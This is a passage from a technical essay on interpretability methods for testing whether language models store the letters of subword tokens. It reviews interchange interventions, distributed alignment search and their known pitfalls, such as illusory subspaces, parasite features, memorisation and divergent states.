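The c dominates because the later letters have a total weight of at most 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67. The model outputs c, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it from the state. The a then dominates, and the process repeats until the word is complete.

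To change "cart" to "cast", the researcher has to subtract 0.16r and add 0.16s. Exchanging the components along r and s with those of "mist" would do that. But a third-letter subspace has to work for every letter, so it would need all 26 directions, and exchanging the components along all of them copies the whole word. Even the two-direction exchange fails when the source is "sort". Its third letter is also r, so the answer shouldn't change, but the exchange brings in the s from the start of "sort" at full strength.

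The successful edit has the same form as Momeni and colleagues' edit for speech sounds. It adds the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors to the state, scaled by

φ(p) = gγᵖ + βp + b.

Here p is the position, and training sets the vectors g, γ, β and b as well as the vector for each symbol. The term gγᵖ lets the change shrink from one position to the next. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, accuracy fell to 21%.

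The edit has an advantage over the exchange because the researcher specifies which symbol to remove. An exchange has to isolate the old symbol's contribution using only the two hidden states. Researchers studying tokens know the spelling, so they could use the same kind of edit. But the edit also worked on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't prove that a network uses a size-based code.

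To check that the exchange method could work in small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained versions that don't receive their own output while repeating the list, and so can't remove the stored symbols one at a time. At size 64, exchanging pairs succeeded in 95% of cases in these networks, which makes the failure in the original network, where only 1% succeeded, much more convincing. At size 48, it succeeded in only 18% of cases, so the original network's failure at that size remains ambiguous.

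It's unclear whether subword models store letters this way. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and they note that the code suits recall in a fixed order but not access to arbitrary positions. A model that used it could spell "cart" from the beginning, but to name the third letter it would first have to remove the c and the a. Subword models also have more space than the small networks, which had to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position with 64 numbers or fewer. Twenty-six letters in nine positions make 234 combinations, and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for a separate direction for each, although it must also hold much besides spelling.

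### Position as size and rotation

Words differ from random lists because some sequences are much more likely than others. Momeni and colleagues tested the size-based code on their word-repeating network, which had learned the 30,000 most frequent English words. Sounds changed the network's state less towards the end of a word, as the code predicts. But the same sound moved the state in a different direction at each position, and for distant positions these directions were nearly perpendicular.

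They therefore added rotation to the size-based edit. The table compares both edits with exchanges that give each position, or each pair of positions, its own subspace. Some tests turned a real word into an invented one, and others did the reverse:

| Intervention | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, one subspace per position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Exchange, one subspace per pair | 17.3% | 22.7% |
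| Edit that changes size | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Edit that changes size and rotates | 72.3% | 92.7% |

Adding rotation helped most from the fourth position on, where the sizes have become too similar to tell positions apart. In a separate comparison, an edit that could use any vector for each position, limited only in how much the vectors could differ, reached 78.0%, so rotation achieves most of what this kind of edit can.

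Momeni and colleagues conclude that positions don't occupy separate subspaces, but their additional results make me doubt that this is so clear-cut. When both the original and the intended word were real, the exchange with one subspace per position succeeded in 56.8% of cases and the exchange of pairs in 70.4%, while both edits exceeded 99%. The edits are still clearly better, but the choice of words moved the simplest exchange from complete failure to success in more than half of cases. All of these results come from one network, and the figures for real words come from a single training run.

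The choice of words could affect a letter exchange just as strongly, which is another reason to score real words such as "cast" separately from strings like "mirt".

### Position counted from either end

A network can also keep letters in perfectly good linear slots that the researcher has labelled wrongly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* gives examples from networks that copy, reverse or interleave sequences of up to six letters. The analysis replaces the network's own encoding of a sequence with

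W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is a vector for a letter, rᵢ is a vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one with every entry of the other. W and b turn the sum into a vector of the right size. If the network still gives the correct output, the formula captures what it needs.

The result depends on how the researcher defines "position". In ten recurrent networks trained to reverse sequences, the formula worked at least 99.98% of the time when each position vector gave the distance from both ends. Counting from the end alone did nearly as well, but counting from the beginning did poorly. For networks trained to copy, counting from the beginning generally worked better. A researcher who looked for the third letter from the left in a reversing network might find nothing, even though the network stores that letter as the second from the right.

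For letters in tokens, the remedy is to test causal models with both kinds of position on words of different lengths. It also makes sense to test a causal model without positions. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a formula that recorded only which letters were present worked well, because the task doesn't depend on the original order. Predicting ordinary text rarely depends on the order of letters inside a token either. A subword model might therefore record that "cart" contains an r without recording where, and exchanging L3 would then fail even though the model holds information about the r.

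With suitable positions, the formula can also be used to edit single letters. The researchers subtracted the vector for the old letter at its position and added the vector for the new one. This worked almost perfectly in the three types of network that compress the sequence into a single vector. The researchers fitted the letter vectors to imitate the network's hidden states and did not train them to change its output, so the success is less likely to result merely from how they found the vectors.

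The formula also covers the size-based code. Momeni and colleagues point out that their edits are compressed versions of the formula that use a simpler multiplication to join the sound and its position. If the position vectors point in independent directions, each letter can have its own subspace, and an exchange can work. In a pure size-based code, the position vector is a single number, so all positions share the same directions.

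The same work includes tests on GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. Across 31 types of edit, the model's answer changed as predicted in 90.3% of cases on average. Replacing one letter in a Python list worked in 99% of cases. But each letter in those lists was a separate token, and the researchers used only single-token words, so the tests don't cover spelling.

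Experiments on editing words in a sentence suggest another reason for failure. To replace a word, it was mostly enough to edit the hidden states at that word's position. Moving a word to another place in the sentence also required editing the states at later positions, and accuracy dropped substantially without those edits. If a model treats letter positions in a word like "strawberry" similarly, exchanging only the state at "berry" may not be enough to move a letter. In that case, the researcher would also have to exchange the states at all later positions.

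### A carry that the search couldn't move

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes a failed swap in a full-sized language model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The study used two versions, one from early in post-training and the finished model. Both wrote out their working as they added four-digit numbers. In each pair of problems, the carry into one column differed, and swapping it should have changed only the digit in that column.

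Boundless distributed alignment search learned a subspace from 1,024 pairs. The researcher tried four layers and two positions and chose the best combination on 256 other pairs. The best combination for both versions was at layer 7, just before the model computes the column in question.

| Result | Early version | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions exchanged, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
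| Predicted answer on the 256 pairs used to choose the site | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer on 64 new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged on the new pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The subspaces did poorly on new problems and no better on the pairs used to choose the site, so these results don't show a failure to generalize. The accuracy on the 1,024 training pairs would show whether the search found a solution that worked only for those pairs or found none.

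Even a random subspace of this size, with 2,100 directions, would on average transfer about half of the difference between two states along any given direction. If one direction at this site controlled the carry, the exchange should have transferred at least half of the difference along it. That might not be enough to change the digit, but it would change the digit's logit. I therefore suspect the site or the causal model more than the search for a subspace.

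An experiment that copied entire hidden states supports the same conclusion. At layer 27 of 32, the researcher replaced the states of the eight tokens before the column calculation. This didn't produce the predicted answer for any of the 64 pairs, and on average it didn't make the predicted digit more likely. The choice of subspace can't explain this failure, because the swap included every direction.

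The model may get the carry from the text in its context. Its written working and the original numbers are still there, so it can read the carry from an earlier line or calculate it again. Exchanging the state at one position doesn't alter that text. The model may also have already used the carry by layer 27. Or it may not add the way people do on paper, in which case no part of the state needs to correspond to a carry.

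Some evidence suggests that the models represent the carry. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the incoming carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, however, they reached only 57 to 61%. In a small exploratory test on 15 pairs of the models' own solutions, copying whole states raised the probability of the predicted digit relative to the original digit by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. The finished model's 12.5% is also hard to dismiss, because it means eight entirely correct predictions in 64 attempts, and an exchange with no effect would score zero.

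Withholding some combinations of letter and position from training would help diagnose a failed intervention. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* fitted its formula to sequences that never had a C in third place, then tested it on sequences that did. In nearly all the networks, the formula did far better than it could have by guessing where the withheld letters belong. If a letter subspace works for combinations seen in training but not for others, the search has probably memorised combinations. If it fails on both, more training words are unlikely to help.

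### Copies and compensation

A model may store the same letter more than once. Exchanging one copy then leaves the others in place, and later layers may continue to use them. GPT-J could still name first letters after Watkins and Bloom removed the probe direction, which suggests that language models store letters more than once.

Csordás and colleagues measured such a failure in a network of size 256. Exchanging one subspace per symbol worked for 18% of lists, while exchanging one per pair of neighbouring symbols worked for 97%. If the list were "cart", the network would store the pairs (c, a), (a, r) and (r, t), so the r would be stored twice. Changing only (r, t) to (s, t) would leave (a, r) in place, and the state would then encode both r and s as the third letter.

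Part of the difference between 18% and 97% may come from the test. The single-symbol exchanges replaced about half the list at once, but the pair exchanges changed only one symbol at a time, which left fewer chances for error. Running the single-symbol exchange on one symbol at a time would give a fairer comparison.

Overlapping pairs also restrict the choice of source. To change "cart" to "cast", the source must contain the pairs (a, s) and (s, t), as "last" and "past" do. "Mist" also has "s" as its third letter, but it contains (i, s) instead of (a, s), so an exchange with it would fail. If exchanges for L3 work only when the source has the same neighbouring letters as the base, that suggests the model stores letters in overlapping groups.

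Compensation is a different problem. A later component may respond to the altered state by restoring the original letter, for example by looking it up from the token's identity, so the second source of the letter doesn't have to be active before the exchange. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected something similar in their small networks, but I know of no experiment that has measured it for letters.

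A researcher can test for compensation by comparing the outputs of the later components in the ordinary run on "cart" with their outputs after the exchange. If some of them push more strongly towards "r" after the exchange, the researcher can repeat it while holding those components at their ordinary values, and the answer should then change to "s". If the components push towards "r" equally strongly in both runs, the model was using another copy of the letter all along, and the exchange has to include that copy too.

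### Letters that appear only when needed

Some letters may not be present yet when the researcher swaps the hidden states. For instance, Hiraoka and Inui's probes recovered later letters well only from the middle layers up, at the position where the model was about to write them.

An item can be in the state from the beginning and still be inaccessible until it's needed, as in the recurrent network of size 64. Csordás and colleagues trained probes to read the whole list from the state after the last symbol. A linear probe got 1% of the lists right, and a multilayer perceptron got 4%. A probe that subtracted each symbol after reading it, as the network itself does, got 97%. The third symbol was in the state, but an ordinary probe couldn't separate it from the stronger symbols before it.

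A subword model may keep only the token's identity in the early hidden state and store the table of spellings in the weights of later layers, like the rival program with its table. Exchanging L3 at the early state would then fail because L3 isn't stored there, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't store the spelling at all.

If the model looks up a letter only when asked, the researcher has to put the question before the word or swap states at later positions. Either choice risks copying the finished answer instead of the letter. One way to avoid this is to use the letter for a different purpose in each run. The source prompt could ask for the third letter of "coat", which is "a", while the base prompt asks whether the third letter of "cart" is a vowel. If copying part of the state changes the base answer from "no" to "yes", it has transferred something about the letter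 "a", because the source answer was "a" rather than "yes". A failure would be less informative, since the model may encode the letter differently for the two prompts.

### Checks that make a failure informative

Before searching for a subspace, the researcher should swap the entire hidden state at the site. If that leaves the third letter of "cart" unchanged, swapping only part of the state there probably won't change it either, and that failure would be little evidence about how the model stores letters. The choice of site can matter a great deal. In Momeni and colleagues' network, which has two state vectors, edits succeeded in 88.8% of cases in one vector and never in the other.

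The researcher should also test the search on a network known to contain letter variables, such as Huang and colleagues' T5-small, which has slots for individual characters. The researcher could apply a fixed random rotation to its hidden states, so that the slots no longer line up with individual coordinates, and check whether distributed alignment search finds them. If it doesn't, then its failure to find letters in another model isn't evidence that they are absent.

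Finally, a score of zero has a margin of error. If none of 64 independent pairs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. With 600 pairs, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

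## Why an intervention can succeed although the letter is not stored that way

Suppose a search finds directions in the hidden state where a swap changes the third letter the model reports for "cart" from "r" to "s", and the swap works equally well for 90% of other pairs. The model may still not store the letter along those directions. The swap may join two parts of the hidden state that are normally unrelated, the search may have memorised its training tokens, or the altered state may trigger a computation that ordinary text never does. Critics of interchange interventions have raised all three objections, and researchers who use the method have answered each, some only partially.

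### Exchanging along a diagonal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an exchange can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. For example, suppose the hidden state at a token consists of two numbers. The first is −1 if the third letter is r and 1 if it is s, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second is 0 for every token, but the network would answer "s" if it were 1. "Cart" has the state (−1, 0), and "mist" has (1, 0).

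If the researcher exchanges the whole state, "cart" gets (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the answer doesn't change. But suppose the researcher exchanges only the component along the diagonal q = (1/√2, 1/√2). With u for the base state and v for the source state, the result is

u + ((v − u) · q) q = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, and the network answers "s".

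Makelov and colleagues call the first axis causally disconnected and the second dormant. Exchanging values along either axis alone has no effect. Exchanging them along the diagonal works because it adds half of the tokens' difference on the first axis to the second. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can settle on such a diagonal because its training objective depends only on the output.

The effect can even match that of a genuine variable. Makelov and colleagues built a small network that copies its input x to the output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Since the second number is always 0, the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, exchanging the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Exchanging only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 +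 1 = 5. Because the outputs are the same, interchange intervention accuracy can't distinguish the two exchanges.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Directions that don't affect an MLP's output are common inside a language model's MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the 3,072 numbers have no effect on its output.

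Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a task about names. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John, then repeats John's name as the one giving away a bottle of milk. GPT-2 Small correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. That research had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to search that MLP for a single direction that carries the signal. They ran the same search on the hidden state after layer 8, where the signal is known to be.

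The table shows how much each exchange reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit, as the causal model predicts.

| Exchanged values | Reduction in logit difference | Answer changes to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
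| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP made the right answer slightly more likely, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference for it. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. We would expect this if the direction is a diagonal between a disconnected direction and a nearly dormant one.

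An intervention is suspicious when swapping part of a representation has the predicted effect but swapping the whole has none. If swapping the part merely works better, the effect can be genuine. In the hidden state, too, swapping the learned direction worked better than swapping the whole state, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction genuine.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

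Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They argue that the directions are facts about how a network represents information, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

Their example is the copying network, where the third number is clearly the right place to intervene. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they put only the second vector into the exchange formula, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. This test would therefore count even the right direction as an illusion.

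However, the 1.8 depends on using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length. Makelov and colleagues exchange the full component along the vector's line, which requires scaling the vector to length 1. The state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the right direction passes. Wu and colleagues expect scaling to increase the discrepancy, but scaling removes it. The misleading diagonal also passes, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, and the useful part of every other direction lies along it. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden state swaps the genuine and misleading directions.

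The reply's general point is more convincing. Ordinary hidden states vary along many directions that the next component ignores, so a genuine direction found by a search will often have an ignored part too. That part counts against a result only if the effect disappears when it is removed.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They repeated the search and got similar results, with an accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the hidden state. GPT-2 itself does the task with 91.6% accuracy, so they regard 4% as a failed search rather than a misleading success. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage with very little effect on the output. If an exchange lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same.

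That example is far from what happened in GPT-2, where the average logit difference was about 3.5, making the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of that difference would reduce the ratio to about 6. This is a substantial effect, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together could change the answer. But nobody would conclude from an accuracy of 4.2% that a model stores letters, so the experiment gives more reason to distrust logit differences than accuracy.

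Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions in GPT-2 XL for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained on a single pair of facts. A direction that only has to produce one answer may not work for any other pair, so they insist on testing with examples not used in training.

### Joining two unrelated features

Testing on new examples doesn't rule out every false success. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where both halves of the diagonal are active on ordinary text. An English language model makes a verb agree with its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Suppose a researcher tests an absurd causal model in which the verb depends on gender instead of number, so "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

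The hidden state may well contain one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls the choice between "is" and "are". Swapping the hidden state's component along the diagonal between them turns a difference in gender into a change of verb. The swap can therefore pass the test even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such "parasite features" when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

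The same could easily happen with letters. In GPT-J, one set of directions distinguishes tokens by their first letter, and adding a direction for "S" makes the model answer "S". Suppose a model has one direction that separates tokens whose third letter is r from those whose third letter is s, and another that favours "s" as an answer. A search could combine the two. Swapping hidden states along the combined direction would work on new tokens, because both directions exist in the model. But after the swap, the model would also tend to answer "s" when asked for the first letter of "cart", so questions about other letters can expose the problem.

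### Maps that fit any program

DAS looks for letters along fixed directions, but some recurrent networks store sequences in ways that this method can't separate. A more flexible map from hidden states to variables might find what a rotation misses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with enough flexibility, the test becomes meaningless. If the map can be any reversible function, any causal model for a task is an abstraction of any network, provided that:

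- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always lead to different hidden states;
- at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own and leave at least one spare in each layer;
- the network does the task correctly.

The proof covers exchanges whose values come from runs on actual inputs, as in DAS. Applied to spelling, the idea is roughly that each token has its own hidden state, so a flexible map can identify "cart" and "mist" and look up their letters in a table of its own. When the researcher exchanges the third letter, the map selects a hidden state that makes the network output "s". The exchange succeeds even though the table of spellings is in the map rather than the network.

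Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice, using a reversible neural network as the map. On the matching task with four objects, interchange intervention accuracy was more than 80% in a network with random weights. On the names task, they used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a sufficiently flexible map, accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The map also worked on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task correctly.

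The map's success depended on the data, though. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. In another experiment, they tested a causal model that stores the identity of the first object. The map's accuracy on its own training data was over 99% with 1,000 examples but below 55% with 1.28 million, where chance is 50%. The map could apparently memorise a small training set but not find a general solution. This matters for a study of letters, which will usually have only a few thousand tokens.

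### How defenders of causal abstraction respond

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map rose with the model's own ability to do the task, while the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that, as of August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. This supports starting with linear maps, but researchers who search mainly for linear variables will mainly find linear ones. Linear maps can also produce false successes, as parasite features show.

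Researchers can also restrict the map in other ways. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables, penalising maps that leave out real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. For letters, the last safeguard could mean replacing the first and third letters of "cart" with letters from two different source words and requiring the model to spell the result.

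The third response is to require success on new data. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a central part.

This response is especially strong for letters. In the task about names, the prompt contains the names and their order, so even a random network passes this information on, and a flexible map can use it. But a subword token's number in the vocabulary doesn't contain its spelling. In a network with random weights, the hidden state for a new token has no systematic connection with its letters, so no map could predict them better than by guessing common letters. If swaps work on new tokens in a trained model, the map must be using something the model learned, though this could still be a correlate, such as a word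 ending, or one half of a parasite feature.

### What sixteen directions can memorise

Restricting the map to a few directions doesn't prevent memorisation. With sixteen directions in a hidden state of width 4,096, the map has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 adjustable numbers. Specifying one of 26 letters takes at most 4.7 bits, so the map has more than three adjustable numbers for each bit needed to record the third letters of 4,000 training tokens (less than 19,000 bits in total).

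If 4,000 hidden states of width 4,096 are linearly independent, a researcher can choose any value for each state and there will be a direction along which the states have those values. Sixteen such directions could give every training token a code for its letter, even if the letters had been assigned at random. To change the model's answer, the swap would also have to move the state along directions that affect the output, but a direction partway between one of those and one that carries the code can do both. Gradient descent may not find such a solution, but high accuracy on the training tokens can't rule it out.

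The test therefore has to use new tokens, not just new pairs. A thousand tokens form 999,000 ordered pairs, so a researcher could easily test on pairs that were not used in the search, even though the search had memorised every token in them. Sutter and colleagues found, for example, that the map worked on new sentences with familiar names but not on new names.

A researcher can also measure memorisation directly by shuffling the third letters among the training tokens and rerunning the search. If the search reaches 85% on the training tokens with the real letters and 80% with the shuffled ones, most of the 85% could be memorisation. This control adapts Hewitt and Liang's random labels to interventions, and Sutter and colleagues note that earlier work on causal abstraction has used the same kind of control.

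### States the model never produces

Even an exchange that generalises may work by putting the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how far altered states differ from natural ones. They used the straight-line distance between individual states and the Earth Mover's Distance between collections of states. The Earth Mover's Distance is the least movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other. For comparison, they also measured it between two collections of natural states.

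The altered states differed by more than this baseline for all three methods they examined: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and boundless DAS. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' results wrong.

Some divergence from natural states is almost unavoidable when an intervention combines coordinates from two hidden states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre as the farthest natural state. The combined state is certain to stay within the natural range only if that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes, so that every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

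Almost any three digits can form a number, but some letters rarely occur together in English. Even a model that stored each letter perfectly in its own slot would enter an unfamiliar state if a swap turned "mist" into "mirt", so divergence isn't evidence against stored letters.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it lies only in directions that have no effect on the later layers. If the model next multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing after that point. Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change that does not affect the final output can still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

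Divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In one example, a small network assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active. Natural states in class A activate only the first or second unit. Grant and colleagues took two states from class B and added the average difference between the classes. Both moved to class A, as intended, but one did so only because the third unit became active. The output is right, but the intervention doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

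When they moved this altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the network no longer assigned it to class A. They take this to confirm that the intervention succeeded because of divergence. However, the nearest mixture is the average of the two natural states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A either. An average of natural states can be just as unlike the states a network normally produces as an altered state is.

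Some effects of divergence appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered state gives class A as intended when an additional input is weak, but class C when that input is somewhat stronger, although natural states would not give C at that strength. Similarly, swapping the hidden state at "cart" might give the right letter in a spelling prompt but disrupt the answer when the prompt asks for a rhyme. The edited GPT-J embeddings that kept their new first letter but lost their meaning may be an example.

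### Keeping altered states close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues propose training the alignment to avoid divergence. For each exchange, they collect natural states that have the variable values the altered state is supposed to have, and average them. They then add a penalty for the distance from this average:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from the average.

The distance depends on both the position and the angle of the two vectors, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. In an experiment with boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

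Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the penalty that compares only the subspaces assigned to the variables, using artificial data with ten classes. Training on this penalty alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual DAS loss, and accuracy was above 99% for both. The alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on groups of classes left out of training. But they point out that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that the network uses only its normal pathways, and this version has so far worked only in simple artificial settings.

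The original penalty is poorly suited to single letters. If the exchange is meant to change the letters of "cart" to c, a, s, t, the only natural state with those letters is that of "cast". Moving the altered state towards it would also transfer the meaning of "cast", but a selective exchange must change only the letter. For "mirt", there may be no natural state at all. The version that compares only subspaces avoids this problem, because the researcher can average the third-letter component over all tokens with s in third place. But it doesn't check whether the new component fits the rest of the state.

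### Requirements for a result about letters

To rule out a misleading diagonal, the researcher has to identify the later components that respond to the exchange, remove the part of each learned direction that doesn't affect them, and show that the exchange still works. Ordinary tokens with r and s must also differ along the part that remains. Exchanging the whole state at "cart" isn't enough, because in an early layer that replaces the word and changes the letter whether or not the learned directions are genuine.

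Makelov and colleagues had evidence of this kind for the order of names. They derived a direction from the attention heads known to use the signal, without training it on swaps. Swapping hidden states along this direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%. Researchers have not yet identified comparable components for letters inside a token.

Testing for parasite features requires questions whose answer isn't the letter itself, such as whether "cart" has the same third letter as "post" after the swap.

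To rule out memorisation, the swap has to work on tokens that were absent from training and whose related forms were absent too. It also has to work clearly better than a search trained on shuffled letters. Tokens with unusual spellings for their type are particularly useful, because a map that infers letters from common word endings should fail on them.

To check for divergence, the researcher should report how far the altered states are from natural ones, alongside the accuracy. If the swap works about as well when the altered state stays within the natural range, a pathway the model doesn't normally use is an unlikely explanation for the result. If it works mainly on the states furthest from that range, the researcher has probably found a way to make the model output a letter, rather than the way it normally spells.
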